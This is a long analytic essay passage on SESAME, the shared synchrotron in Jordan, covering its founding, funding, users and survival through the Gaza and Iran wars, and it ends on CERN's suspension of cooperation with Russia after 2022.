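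The machine became available because of German reunification, after which Berlin built a new synchrotron in the east of the city and no longer needed BESSY I, its older one in the west. Herman Winick of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, now called SLAC, learned in 1997 that the Berlin laboratory planned to scrap BESSY I, and proposed recycling it in the Middle East (SLAC, 2011). He worked on the plan with Gustav-Adolf Voss, a German accelerator builder. *SESAME*, a case study for the S4D4C project by Rungius, Flink and colleagues (2022), reports from interviews that there had also been talk of sending the machine to Poland or Romania. Voss presented the idea in Turin to 31 scientists from Israel and Arab countries, who welcomed it. Herwig Schopper agreed to lead a steering group.

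The German research ministry thought the project too risky to pay for and wanted the machine dismantled by the end of 1999. That June, UNESCO invited governments from the Middle East and the Mediterranean to Paris, where they set up an interim council under Schopper. The council had no budget, and dismantling would cost $600,000. UNESCO's new director-general, Koïchiro Matsuura, provided two-thirds of this from money the Japanese government had given him to spend as he chose.

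Seven members offered twelve sites between them. Iran's entry rules counted against its offer, because scientists from every member had to be able to visit. Jordan could admit them all and had signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1994, but Schopper could not get a meeting with anyone senior enough in the Jordanian government. He turned to a former student, by then vice-president of a Jordanian university, who invited him to dinner with a cousin of King Abdullah II. The next day the king offered a site in writing. The interim council met at CERN in April 2000 and chose it.

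The timing of the decision was lucky, because the Camp David peace talks failed that July and the second Palestinian uprising began in September. The project continued through the worst of the violence. UNESCO's executive board approved the statutes in May 2002, and the dismantled BESSY I left for Jordan in June. By January 2003 seven members had joined: Bahrain, Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. The laboratory formally came into existence in April 2004, and Cyprus and Iran also joined.

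These dates count partly in SESAME's favour. The idea needed the thaw of the 1990s, so SESAME cannot have caused that thaw, but Israel and the Palestinian Authority joined while their people were killing each other. Joining committed governments to little, though. Members had to pay annual dues from 2004, but they did not have to help pay for building the accelerator.

### A council for governments that do not recognise each other

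Iran does not recognise Israel, and Turkey and Cyprus have no diplomatic relations. These governments would not have signed a treaty with each other, so Schopper used a solution from CERN's founding. Each government sent UNESCO a document, signed by its head of state or an authorised representative, saying that it wished to join. UNESCO kept these documents and SESAME's statutes, which the founders had mostly copied from CERN's. The members then had obligations to a common organisation without having to recognise one another.

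Hostile states already sat together at the United Nations, but it was more unusual for them to jointly own a machine and set its budget. Each member has one vote on SESAME's council, as at CERN. UNESCO's director-general also has a vote, so that UNESCO can mediate.

The statutes use the term "members" rather than "member states" because some members did not recognise others as states. Schopper says he settled the Palestinians' title in the laboratory's paperwork by telephone from Amman, passing messages between Yasser Arafat on one line and an Israeli ministry on the other. After the United Nations General Assembly upgraded the Palestinians' status in 2012, they asked to appear in the charter as the "state of Palestine", and Israel threatened to walk out. Khaled Toukan, SESAME's Jordanian director, told the Associated Press that Arab members had persuaded the Palestinians to wait rather than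 endanger the project (Laub (2017), in *Despite conflicts, Mideast research center to launch in fall*).

The council's first three presidents were Schopper, the British physicist Chris Llewellyn Smith and the German physicist Rolf Heuer. All came from outside the member countries, so no member had to accept a rival as president, although Israelis and Iranians have both served as vice-presidents. Each had been director-general of CERN and brought contacts in the European laboratories that SESAME needed for equipment and training.

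Staff and delegates mostly avoided politics. Hossein Khosroabadi, a physicist from Tehran, worked on one of the beamlines, the stations that carry light from the ring to an experiment. He told Laub, "If you start talking politics, it makes a problem for us." Rabinovici compares the council to a parallel universe, but admits that politics sometimes intruded and that in a few cases "a bitter taste remains".

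The habit of silence on politics weakens the claim that SESAME builds trust between rivals. It lets an Iranian and an Israeli trust each other on magnets and budgets, which is trust at the second level. But if neither can mention the conflict, they can hardly learn anything about it to tell their governments. SESAME's rules make cooperation possible with very little trust between governments, so their cooperation does not show that trust has grown.

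### The attacks on Iranian physicists in 2010

On 12 January 2010 a bomb on a motorcycle killed Masoud Alimohammadi outside his home in Tehran. He was Iran's delegate to the SESAME council. The Iranian government had chosen him for the role in 2008, according to the Committee of Concerned Scientists, a human rights group. State media called him a nuclear scientist, but Physics World's *Fear grips Iranian academics* identified him, from his publications, as a mathematical physicist who had recently worked on dark energy.

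On 29 November attackers on motorbikes fixed bombs to the cars of two nuclear researchers from Tehran's Shahid Beheshti University. Majid Shahriari died and Fereydoon Abbasi survived. Dacey (2010) reported in *Fear rises among Iranian physicists* that both had formal roles in SESAME. Shahriari was an adviser who had attended one council meeting, and Abbasi sat on Iran's advisory committee for the project. Both also had much closer links to Iran's nuclear programme than Alimohammadi had. The head of Iran's atomic energy agency said Shahriari had worked on "one of the great projects" there, and the United Nations had put Abbasi on a sanctions list in 2007.

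Iran blamed Israel and the United States for the killings. After the first, Tehran's prosecutor said that the CIA and Israel's Mossad "most likely have had a hand in it", according to The Forward's *Iranians Link Killing of Nuclear Scientist to Israel*. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad blamed "the Zionist regime and Western governments" for the November attacks. Nobody had claimed responsibility by then. Some Iranian media have accused the MEK, an exiled opposition group, of helping the killers. Iran International reported in 2025 that the group denies any part in either death.

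SESAME is an unlikely motive for the November attacks, since both targets did nuclear work that made them valuable to Iran. Alimohammadi's death is harder to explain. In an informal conversation, Rabinovici had once asked him whether Iran wanted its own accelerator, but got no clear answer. Rabinovici barely knew Alimohammadi and had "no idea whatsoever" why anyone would kill him (Ynet's *Iranian physicist acquainted with Israeli scientists*). Toukan later said that Alimohammadi died several days after a council meeting in Jordan, which would make the timing look suspicious. But Ynet reported that January that SESAME's last gathering there had been the previous November.

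The council continued its work. According to Toukan, it next met about six months after the first killing. On 31 May 2010, Israeli commandos had killed nine Turkish activists on a ship bound for Gaza, and Toukan remembered this too as "a very tense moment". Llewellyn Smith, then the council's president, responded to the November attacks by stressing that a synchrotron light source is not a nuclear facility.

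Iran stayed in the organisation although it accused another member of murdering its delegate. In May 2011, six months after Shahriari's death, it offered money for the accelerator alongside Israel. This is the best evidence from these years that a shared laboratory can keep hostile governments in the same organisation. But Iran had reasons to stay that required no trust in Israel. It was planning its own synchrotron and needed trained people, and it would have lost its vote by leaving, while Israel kept one.

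### Who paid for the accelerator

BESSY I could not attract good scientists by itself, because newer machines elsewhere produced much better light. In 2004 the council decided to build a new ring, 133 metres around and with three times the energy, and to use parts of BESSY I only to feed electrons into it. The new ring would have straight sections for magnets that shake the electrons from side to side to produce far more intense light. The members had joined before this decision, and many had small science budgets. Llewellyn Smith said on CERN's website that the richer countries in the region were unwilling to join "for political reasons". Jordan finished the building in 2008, but it stayed almost empty for years.

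The breakthrough came from the rival members. In May 2011 Iran, Israel and Jordan each promised $1 million a year for five years if another member matched them that year and at least one more did so later (Feder (2011), in *Open SESAME?*). Rabinovici had asked Israel's finance ministry for $5 million. Officials visited the laboratory, then agreed on condition that others paid too. In March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey pledged $5 million each. Israel and Iran were then in open confrontation over Iran's nuclear programme, and Turkey had expelled Israel's ambassador six months earlier over the Gaza ship. Llewellyn Smith called the agreement "kind of remarkable" (Brumfiel (2012), in *Clashing nations back SESAME*).

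Israel, Jordan and Turkey paid, but Iran still had not when Lausi and colleagues wrote in 2025. Iran says it recognises the debt but sanctions prevent payment, and Rungius and colleagues accept that it was willing to pay its dues and could not transfer the money. This is believable for 2012, when Western sanctions had cut most Iranian banks off from the international payment system. It is a little less convincing for January 2016 to 2018, when the nuclear agreement had lifted many of the sanctions, although the United States still barred Iran from using American banks and many foreign banks remained cautious. In either case, the conflict over Iran's nuclear programme cost the laboratory money, and neither UNESCO's auspices nor goodwill on the council could prevent that.

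Israel had made its offer conditional on the others' contributions, but it paid its share even though Iran had not paid. It may have had some trust in the project, or it may just have valued having a finished machine in a neighbouring country.

The members' pledges also persuaded outsiders to contribute. In 2013 the European Union gave CERN €5 million to design and buy the new ring's magnets together with SESAME's staff. Italy paid €1 million for the cavities that accelerate the electrons. At the exchange rates of the time, the main cash contributions to the new ring were roughly these:

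| Contributor | Amount | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | $5 million | 5 million |
| Jordan | $5 million | 5 million |
| Turkey | $5 million | 5 million |
| Iran | $5 million pledged | none paid |
| European Union, through CERN | €5 million | about 6.6 million |
| Italy | €1 million | about 1.3 million |

By this estimate, members paid about two-thirds of the cash and outsiders one-third. Israel and Turkey, whose relations were then very bad, together paid a little over two-fifths. The members' share falls to about two-fifths if we also count €2.5 million in earlier European Union aid, Italy's later gifts (partly for a guest house), and about $7 million from the European Union for a solar power plant. SESAME needed the plant because electricity accounted for up to 40 per cent of its annual budget.

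Equipment and property are harder to price. Jordan gave the land and the building. The two machines that feed the ring came from BESSY I, and Germany, Switzerland, Britain and Italy supplied most of the parts for the beamlines. Feder put the construction cost, including Jordan's land and building, at $110 million, of which $35 million was still missing in 2011. So the largest contribution may well have come from Jordan, which was already at peace with Israel.

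Members were also supposed to cover the running costs. In 2018 Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey each owed $913,000, Cyprus, Egypt and Jordan about $520,000 each, and the Palestinians about $50,000, a total of nearly $5.3 million. Rungius and colleagues found that only Cyprus, Israel, Jordan and Turkey generally paid in full. Their dues came to about $2.9 million, close to the roughly $3 million the laboratory spent on running costs that year. The council could do little to members in arrears except expel them, which would also end any hope of getting the money. Only Bahrain lost its membership this way, in April 2017, after twelve years without a payment.

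The shortage of money delayed construction by years, and in December 2013 the roof collapsed under snow. The staff protected the equipment with plastic sheets and tested the smaller of the two rings under the open sky. King Abdullah opened the laboratory on 16 May 2017.

### The founders' story and an outside study

Rabinovici remembers the opening ceremony as proof of what SESAME had achieved. Delegates of hostile governments listened to each other without leaving the room and gave "essentially the same speech" about understanding through collaboration. But Israel's science minister, Ofir Akunis, did not attend. According to Middle East Eye's *Science and politics collide at launch of Middle East's CERN*, he pulled out because of Jordan's response to the death of a Jordanian citizen, who was killed that weekend after stabbing a policeman in East Jerusalem.

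In their accounts, the founders give much of the credit to trust among scientists. Rabinovici writes that the committee he and Fubini formed "had built sufficient trust among the parties" to turn the offer of BESSY I into a real project. Schopper (2017) writes in *The light of SESAME* that founding the laboratory sometimes required "quite unconventional procedures not disclosed in any official document", which makes his memoir valuable but hard to check.

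Rungius and colleagues studied SESAME as outsiders, interviewing five people at length, talking with others at a users' meeting in Amman in December 2018 and attending a council meeting in Paris. They relied mainly on Schopper and Llewellyn Smith for the events of the founding, so their account of those events does not independently confirm the founders' own. However, they give more weight to chance and describe a project that could have failed at several points. They also stress that scientists started it and governments followed. Rabinovici similarly says that scientists and officials took their people to a place "their governments most likely never dreamt of". If so, SESAME's founding is poor evidence that the governments had come to trust each other.

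The study's account differs most from the founders' on how scientists in the region saw the project. Among those who suspected a political agenda, some believed the European Union would not have paid without Israel as a member, and others thought Germany had given them a machine it no longer wanted. Many Arab researchers valued SESAME mainly for access to a synchrotron, because European laboratories often rejected their proposals. Israelis needed it less because they had access to European machines.

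One scientist told Rungius and colleagues that an Israeli had the right to work at SESAME, but he would not collaborate with one himself. He said that a group had walked out of a recent users' meeting when an Israeli gave a talk. Others at the laboratory called it "an oasis of peace". The interviews were too few to establish which view was more common, and the study's stated aim was to describe how people saw SESAME, not to measure its effect on peace. But the walkout shows that a shared interest in synchrotrons did not guarantee even polite contact. Rabinovici had seen diplomats stay in their seats in 2017, but they were a king's guests at a public ceremony, and leaving would have insulted their host.

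The hope of building trust helped SESAME win over UNESCO, CERN and European donors. But bringing rivals together also made other countries reluctant to join, and Rungius and colleagues suggest that a smaller group might have finished sooner. Taiwan and South Korea, which also relied on foreign experts, were each willing to spend about $100 million on a national synchrotron. Each could set its budget alone, whereas SESAME needed agreement among members that included Iran and Israel.

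## SESAME in use and at war, 2017 to 2026

SESAME's first users arrived on 17 July 2018, fourteen months after King Abdullah opened the laboratory. By then, hostile governments had shown that they could own a machine together. It was still unclear whether their scientists would meet there or the laboratory would keep working when its members went to war.

SESAME has done well scientifically for its size. Lausi and colleagues count 1,038 proposals for experiments from 45 countries, and 133 publications by 12 March 2025. The first call for proposals drew 55, and recent calls have averaged about 150 every six months. Between 50 and 60 per cent of applicants now receive time on the machine (beam time). Five beamlines were working in 2025 and a sixth was nearly ready. A Turkish team published the first paper, on a way to make synthetic fuel from waste glycerol. Other groups have studied battery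 materials, polluted soil near a Jordanian steel factory and the copper in ancient teeth.

### Who applies for beam time

Khaled Toukan, the laboratory's director, gave a breakdown by country in a talk at CERN in March 2024:

| Applicants from | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 156 | 21% |
| Turkey | 120 | 16% |
| Jordan | 92 | 13% |
| Iran | 90 | 12% |
| Pakistan | 74 | 10% |
| Cyprus | 30 | 4% |
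| Palestine | 23 | 3% |
| Israel | 19 | 3% |
| Non-members | 125 | 17% |
| Total | 729 | |

These figures appear to stop just before the Gaza war. SESAME had received 572 proposals when it announced its plan for 2024 to 2028. The next call brought in 157 more, for a total of 729, and closed on 30 September 2023, a week before Hamas attacked Israel.

Israelis and Palestinians, whose conflict SESAME's founders had most in mind, together sent fewer than 6 per cent of the proposals. Israelis had little need for SESAME because they could use better machines in Europe, while many Palestinians lacked the equipment at home to prepare a competitive proposal. Iranians applied almost five times as often as Israelis. Scientists seem to have come to SESAME mainly because they needed a synchrotron, and that need doesn't necessarily bring enemies together.

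Not every proposal leads to a visit, either. SESAME had accepted 350 of the 729, but Toukan did not break down the accepted proposals by country. Early figures for the infrared beamline, from SESAME (2019), show how much submissions and acceptances can differ. Iranians submitted three proposals and won time for one, Pakistanis submitted four and won none, and the only Palestinian proposal failed. No Israelis submitted proposals in that round. The number of registered users, 1,538 in 2023, is no better a guide, since people can register without visiting.

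SESAME's published figures do not show how many Israelis, Iranians and Palestinians have come, or how often they were there at the same time. This is the most important missing information in the case, because contact between rival scientists is the lowest of the four levels, and any effect that visiting scientists have on the higher levels depends on it. The laboratory might have changed some minds if fifty Israelis had each spent a week alongside Iranians, but if only three had, its value for peace would have to come from the council and the staff.

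A rough calculation suggests that Israeli and Iranian visits overlapped about three times. If proposals from both countries succeeded at the average rate, they led to about 9 Israeli and 43 Iranian experiments. If each experiment lasted five days and the ring ran for 200 days a year over five years, each Israeli visit had about a one in three chance of overlapping with an Iranian one. The real figure could be zero or several times higher, because the pandemic disrupted travel and success rates may have differed, but nineteen proposals cannot have led to hundreds of meetings.

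The laboratory could probably produce the real figure, since it assigns the beam time and runs the guest house, but it may have good reasons not to. An Iranian who stayed there in the same week as an Israeli might face questions at home, and with numbers this small even a yearly total could identify individuals.

### Separate experiments in one building

Even scientists who visit at the same time need not work together. A team applies in one of two rounds a year, describing its samples and the measurements it wants. The scientist in charge of the beamline checks whether the experiment is feasible, and a panel of outside experts judges its merit. If the proposal succeeds, the team receives a fixed number of shifts, during which it puts its samples in the beam and records data to analyse at home. An Italian group studying the effects of radiation on stress hormones had 14 shifts over five days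 in November 2018.

Teams are small. According to SESAME's *General Information*, a guide for applicants, users from member countries usually receive support for two people per experiment. Gianluca Iori, who runs the beamline for three-dimensional X-ray imaging, told el-Showk (2023) that each beamline is "basically a different laboratory". Two teams from hostile countries can therefore use light from the same ring on the same day without speaking to each other.

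At Serpukhov, by contrast, each group's reputation depended on apparatus the other had built. The big detectors at CERN create the same dependence among thousands of people. An Israeli team at SESAME relies on the staff who run the ring and the beamline but does not have to rely on an Iranian team, so members of the two teams may make friends over dinner but have no professional reason to.

The sixth beamline will separate users further. A Turkish consortium is paying for it and will have part of its beam time reserved for users from Turkey. This is a sensible way to raise money that SESAME badly needs from a member, but it brings the laboratory a little closer to being a set of national facilities under one roof.

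Some experiments do involve more than one country. *President of the Federal Republic of Germany visits SESAME laboratory*, a news page for the world's light sources, describes a study of ancient glass that brought together users from Italy, Jordan, Palestine, Switzerland and Turkey, none of which are enemies of one another. Researchers from Cyprus, which has no diplomatic relations with Turkey, planned to examine ancient bones, teeth and hair from Cyprus, Turkey, Iran and Syria. That project used samples from rival countries but may not have brought together scientists from them.

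A check of the author lists would settle whether any of the 133 publications has both Israeli and Iranian authors, or both Israeli and Palestinian ones. There are strong reasons to expect few or none. Maher Natsheh, acting president of An-Najah National University in the West Bank, told the American journalist Alan Boyle in 2019 that Palestinian education officials had ruled out papers with Israeli co-authors as "normalization", meaning that such papers would make the occupation look acceptable. Palestinians were willing to work with other Arab researchers, at SESAME and elsewhere.

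Iranians faced a similar obstacle. Brian Rosen of Tel Aviv University, the first Israeli to lead an experiment at SESAME, had worked happily with several Iranians for three or four years at the University of Illinois. After he moved to Israel, he asked whether they wanted to collaborate. He told Abbany (2019), in *SESAME Field Trip*, that they were afraid of what a joint paper with an Israeli could mean for their families in Iran. Rosen and the Iranians already had the trust that a shared laboratory is supposed to create, but fear of a government stopped them from collaborating, and SESAME could not remove that fear.

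### What visitors say about each other

Most of the public testimony comes from journalists' visits and a few longer interviews. Giorgio Paolucci, then SESAME's scientific director, told The World (2018) that people travelled there with their samples "and above everything to interact with each other". He said this in March, four months before the first users arrived, so he was describing what he hoped would happen.

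Semën Gorfman, a materials scientist at Tel Aviv University, had visited SESAME three times when Horizons interviewed him for *Can research bring peace to the Middle East* (2024). He had shared a guest house with an Iranian researcher and greatly enjoyed working with an Egyptian beamline scientist, but he called SESAME "just a drop in the ocean" as a contribution to peace. He said visitors who stayed on site talked to each other but saw less of the staff, who mostly lived in Amman and took a bus home at four in the afternoon. He thought more beamlines and more staff would help.

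Gorfman had also worked with Iranians for years in other research groups, and he met people from all over the world at light sources in France, Germany and Italy. His experience offers a rare comparison, and it suggests that Israeli scientists can meet Iranians without SESAME, perhaps more easily, because Western laboratories have more visitors. SESAME may matter more to scientists who seldom get time at European laboratories, but those scientists have been less willing to talk about meeting Israelis.

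Serdar Altın, a physicist at Inonu University in Turkey, told Horizons that SESAME had made his results more solid and that he found it easier to get time there than at Soleil, the French light source. He said he never thought about his colleagues' nationality, and he considered money a bigger problem for science in the region than political tension. He didn't credit the laboratory with changing his view of anyone.

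The closest contact is probably among the permanent staff. There were only about 45 of them in 2019, but they came from several countries and worked together every day, and Rungius and colleagues heard that their bonds were strong. Training courses and the annual users' meeting brought together more people than the short research stays did. At one users' meeting, though, a group walked out on an Israeli speaker. In 2015, supporters trying to raise money for a cafeteria argued that scientists in CERN's cafeteria had passed messages to their governments during the Cold War, but there is little evidence for this in the record.

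These interviews are weak evidence that SESAME made its users friendlier, because they may already have been open to one another. Roy Beck, who represents Israel on the council, told Abbany that people who use synchrotrons are "by nature open-minded" because they have to combine their own science with another kind. Before his first visit, Rosen doubted that scientists who feared contact with Israelis would come to SESAME at all.

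Public accounts of SESAME also leave out the scientists with the most to lose by speaking. In late 2024 the magazine Horizons approached nine scientists from Palestine, Iran and Egypt, and none would speak publicly. Some were uncomfortable "talking about peace when bombs are falling". Others were resigned, and the magazine printed one remark that politicians in the region "do not listen to scientists". Praise for SESAME from people who can speak freely is therefore not a fair sample of its users' views, although the refusals do not prove that these scientists disliked their Israeli colleagues. The refusals are also evidence against trust between governments, since scientists who cannot safely speak about a foreign colleague are unlikely to recommend that colleague's government to their own.

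### Palestinians and Syrians

SESAME is a short drive from the West Bank, but the roads and the border are unpredictable. Ahmed Bassalat, a physicist at An-Najah, thought that with beam time he could make the trip from Nablus and back in a day. *Rocky science and diplomacy in the Middle East* (Abbany, 2019) described closed roads and checkpoints that could stretch a simple Palestinian commute into days. As of September 2019, no Palestinian proposal had won beam time.

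The selection procedure was part of the reason. SESAME gave about three-quarters of its operating time to outside proposals and chose them on scientific merit, which favours universities with modern equipment and experienced staff. Some Palestinian departments were using British equipment from the 1950s. In a later article, Abbany concluded that Palestinians were "essentially locked out". Paolucci replied that SESAME trained Palestinian students and kept some time for education. That time came from the remaining quarter, which also had to cover maintenance and the staff's own research.

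An unnamed person on Abbany's trip suggested lowering the standard for Palestinians until they had gained experience. This would have served the founders' political aim, but might have weakened the reputation the laboratory needed to attract good users. Hadil Abualrob, another An-Najah physicist, hoped to avoid the problem by working on the machine itself, since she was an expert on the magnets that make its light more intense.

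Palestinians are no longer locked out of SESAME. By September 2023 they had submitted 23 proposals, more than Israelis had, and at least one Palestinian had joined the study of ancient glass. But Gordon Allport thought contact worked best between people of equal status, and Israelis and Palestinians do not come to SESAME as equals. A European programme that paid for research trips mainly supported users from Turkey, Israel and Cyprus, according to Rungius and colleagues.

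Many Palestinians also objected to the contact itself. Journalists on Abbany's trip heard the phrase "No collaboration under occupation" on one campus after another. Sameer Shadeed, an associate professor at An-Najah, dealt with Israelis over checkpoints and permits because he had no choice, but he refused to work with them on the West Bank's water shortage, which he believed they had caused. His objection counts against the idea that a common scientific interest can help people set aside a political quarrel, because for him the scientific question was part of the quarrel.

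Syria borders Jordan but does not belong to SESAME, and Toukan's list of countries that had sent proposals did not include Syria. The selection rules do not exclude Syrians, since scientists from dozens of non-member countries have applied. But the laboratory's usual travel support is for users from member countries, so a Syrian team would probably have to find its own money after more than a decade of civil war and sanctions.

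### The Gaza war

Gorfman had planned his fourth visit for 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas's attack, but cancelled it. More than a year later, he doubted that he could persuade his students to go and said he would hesitate himself, although he meant to return once things improved. He stayed at home because he was not sure he would be safe. Jordan had not banned him, as far as he told Horizons, and nobody at SESAME had turned him away.

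The laboratory kept working. HIFIS's *Session 7* (2023), a conference timetable, lists a meeting at SESAME for early December 2023, two months into the war, with speakers from Hamburg and Grenoble. The new imaging beamline received its first users on 11 February 2024, and Altın came from Turkey that year. SESAME had received 1,038 proposals by early 2025. Toukan's earlier count was 729, so 309 of them, almost a third, came after the war began. Applications held steady at about 150 a round.

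This is an achievement for a laboratory about an hour's drive from Amman, in a country with a large Palestinian population that was furious about Gaza. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 309 by country, and Israelis had sent so few proposals before that the total could have held up even if all of them had stopped applying. On present evidence, the war left the research largely intact but interrupted at least some of the contact between Israelis and their neighbours, which had made SESAME different from other light sources.

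### The wars on Iran

In June 2025 two SESAME members, Israel and Iran, fought each other directly. Israel attacked in the middle of the month, beginning a twelve-day war in which it struck important nuclear and military sites, as AFP reported in *Iran meets European powers amid threats of UN sanctions snapback* (2025). Iran fired missiles at Israel across Jordanian airspace. Israel killed nuclear scientists including Fereydoon Abbasi, the former SESAME adviser who had survived the 2010 attack, and this time it claimed responsibility.

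A longer war followed in 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and bombs hit Iranian research institutes. The American and Iranian presidents signed a framework agreement in June, after more than three months of war, according to Al-Monitor's *US, Israel nukes brought no advantage in Mideast war talks* (2026). But in late October, Jordan and Iran were still discussing how to reach a "sustainable ceasefire" between Tehran and Washington (Middle East Monitor, 2026).

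It is unclear whether SESAME stopped its beam during either war. A pause of a few weeks would not mean much, since most light sources shut down that long every year for maintenance without lasting harm. Travel was probably the greater difficulty, because fighting closes airspace and makes universities reluctant to send people abroad. The damage to research institutes may have longer effects, because an Iranian team has little use for beam time without a working laboratory at home to prepare its samples and analyse its data.

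There is better evidence about the council, which seems to have kept to its timetable of two meetings a year through the pandemic, the Gaza war and the June 2025 war. Documents cited by Rungius and colleagues show that it held its 30th and 31st meetings in 2017. At two a year, the first meeting of 2026 should have been the 48th, and the council did hold its 48th meeting on 19 and 20 May 2026, before the June agreement. It met at the European light source in Grenoble, though not necessarily as a wartime precaution, since it had also met in Paris in 2018. In its report of the meeting, ESRF (2026), which runs the Grenoble facility, still listed both Iran and Israel as members.

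ESRF did not report which delegations came to Grenoble. Rolf Heuer, the council's president, thanked his hosts for making "each of us" feel at home, but did not say whether both an Iranian and an Israeli were there. Paolucci had once told The Jordan Times that, to his knowledge, no other organisation had the two countries "sitting at the same table". That was an exaggeration even then, since both belong to the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency. For the war years, an attendance list would be better evidence of contact than speeches about bridges. If either country's delegates were absent, it would mean that the membership had survived on paper while the contact had lapsed.

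At a symposium in October 2026, Israeli and Syrian speakers took part online. Video lets people who could not travel or would not feel safe speak anyway, and it spares their hosts a political problem. But online speakers miss the dinners and the shared guest house, where visitors to SESAME say they got to know each other.

None of the accounts of these wars describes SESAME as helping to end them. Governments that wanted to talk had other channels. Jordan's foreign minister, Ayman Safadi, met his Iranian counterpart, Abbas Araghchi, at the United Nations in New York in September 2026. As SESAME's host and most generous member, Jordan had as much reason as any government to use the laboratory as a channel to Iran, but it used its foreign ministry instead.

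### Pakistan's wish to leave

Pakistan is the member most likely to leave, though it is not at war with any of the others. Lausi and colleagues report in a footnote that it "has indicated its inclination to leave the organization", but give no reason. ESRF still listed Pakistan as a member in May 2026 and said SESAME was looking for more members.

Money may be the explanation, as Pakistan was already behind with its dues in 2018. A reader from Karachi complained in a letter to The Express Tribune (2024) that the country had not paid its fee for the past few years. The letter is weak evidence, because it also listed Bahrain as a member seven years after Bahrain had lost its place. Pakistan does not recognise Israel, and the war in Gaza may have made membership harder to defend at home, but no Pakistani official appears to have said so.

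If Pakistan left, SESAME would lose little of the money it actually receives. The scientific loss would be greater, because Pakistanis had submitted a tenth of all proposals. They could still apply as applicants from a non-member country, though probably without the usual travel support. Pakistan's departure would also be awkward for the founders' story, since a Pakistani, Abdus Salam, had the idea of a synchrotron for the region.

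Pakistan's case also affects how to interpret the other members' decision to stay. Leaving seems to depend on cost and interest as much as on friendship or hostility. A government can drift away from a laboratory even when it is not at war with any other member, while two governments at war remain members because neither has found a good enough reason to leave.

### What survival is worth

SESAME's defenders regard its survival as the achievement. Eliezer Rabinovici told Boyle in 2019 that the founders had shown scientific cooperation could take hold in the region. "Nobody can take that away from us," he said, and he expected people to judge the laboratory from then on by its science. In July 2026, a few weeks after the framework agreement with Iran, Chris Llewellyn Smith argued in *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together* that political tension was nothing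 new but that the harm from blocking or delaying collaboration was growing.

Their case deserves weight, because leaving SESAME would have been an easy way for a government to show its public how much it hated an enemy. China left Dubna in 1965 without having fought the Soviet Union, yet by May 2026 neither Iran nor Israel had left SESAME, even after Israel bombed Iran.

But staying in SESAME also cost members little. Iran had submitted 90 proposals by September 2023 while owing the laboratory millions of dollars, and it kept its seat on the council. An organisation that requires so little of its members can survive almost any quarrel between them, so SESAME's survival is evidence of patient management and low costs, but only weak evidence of trust.

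SESAME has brought some scientists from hostile countries into the same building, though probably few came as visitors. Gorfman's warm relations with an Egyptian colleague and an Iranian housemate are signs of trust between scientists, but he had found the same warmth elsewhere, and nobody has documented an Israeli and an Iranian risking their reputations on a joint result. The council remained a channel between governments, but no one is known to have used it for anything except running the laboratory. There is no sign that SESAME influenced the wars.

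Lausi and colleagues come close to conceding this. They write that SESAME has proved it can bring excellent science to the region, but that its other aim, getting people from warring countries to work together for peaceful ends, "remains elusive". They still call the laboratory a beacon of hope. Heuer, the council's president, is one of the three, and heads of such institutions rarely put this in print.

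Herwig Schopper's argument about the "day after" may soon be tested at SESAME. Iran has long given sanctions as its reason for not paying its $5 million pledge, and the June 2026 agreement prepared the way for talks on lifting them. If the sanctions are lifted and Iran pays, and if Gorfman and his students return to Jordan before Israelis resume other ties in the region, then maintaining a means of contact that few people used for years will have had some value.

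## CERN's break with Russia, and the ties that continued through Dubna and ITER

Israel and Iran both stayed in SESAME while they were at war with each other. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024, although none of its member states was fighting Russia. One reason for the difference is that Russia was never a member of CERN. It took part under an agreement that came up for renewal every five years, so CERN's members had to decide by a set date whether to continue.

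### How close the cooperation had become

Russia and CERN worked together far more closely after the Cold War than during it. CERN made Russia an observer in 1991, and a 1996 protocol set out Russia's first contributions to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), according to CERN's *Russian Federation (Observer status suspended)* (2024). The LHC is a ring 27 kilometres around in which beams of protons collide at the highest energies any accelerator has reached. Russian institutes helped build the collider and the four large detectors that record its collisions.

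For one of these detectors, CMS, Russia supplied brass from more than a million shell casings that the Soviet Navy had stored since the Second World War. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) dates the deliveries to 2002 and 2003. Workers melted the casings and machined them into parts of a calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles by stopping them. Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024), in *A Science4Peace initiative*, compare the result to the United Nations sculpture of a man beating a sword into a ploughshare. But the casings were almost sixty years old, so Russia gave up little military strength.

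Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia worked at CERN, several hundred of them from JINR. Most worked there temporarily. *Window to the West* (2024), an article on the Russian science news site T-invariant, puts the number who worked permanently at CERN at about 200.

In 2012 Russia applied for associate membership, which carries more rights than observer status and would have cost it about 10 million euros a year. It withdrew the application in March 2018. The two sides settled for a new International Cooperation Agreement, the kind of contract that allows institutes from non-member states to take part in CERN's work. They signed it on 16 April 2019, and it took effect that December for a five-year term.

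Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 did not stop CERN and Russia from drawing closer. CERN's council made JINR an observer that September, as the physicist Tetiana Hryn'ova (2026) points out in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*. By 2022 Russian physicists had spent three decades in closer contact with Western colleagues than at any time in the Cold War, and their government still invaded Ukraine. Hardly anyone claims that a laboratory can prevent a war by itself, and nobody knows how Russia would have behaved without CERN. But if so much contact has any effect on governments, it was too weak to show in Russia's decision to invade.

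### From suspension to notice

CERN's council held an extraordinary meeting on 8 March 2022, twelve days after the invasion of Ukraine. It suspended Russia's observer status, ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions and promised to support Ukrainian physicists. In the resolution (CERN, 2022), the delegates recalled that CERN had always regarded collaboration across borders "as a driver for peace". They also acknowledged the many Russian scientists who rejected the war and with whom CERN had "trustfully cooperated". The governments suspended the relationship with Russia even though they recognised that the scientists trusted each other.

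On 25 March the council condemned Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion. It endorsed a halt to exchanges of money, materials and staff. It also cancelled or suspended joint events and stopped admitting new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes, though those who already had access could stay. On 16 June it said it intended to let the Russian agreement lapse. The agreement would renew automatically for another five years unless one side gave at least six months' written notice, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). The council therefore had about two years to change its mind. Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, described this as "leaving the door ajar", in a statement that Courthouse News carried.

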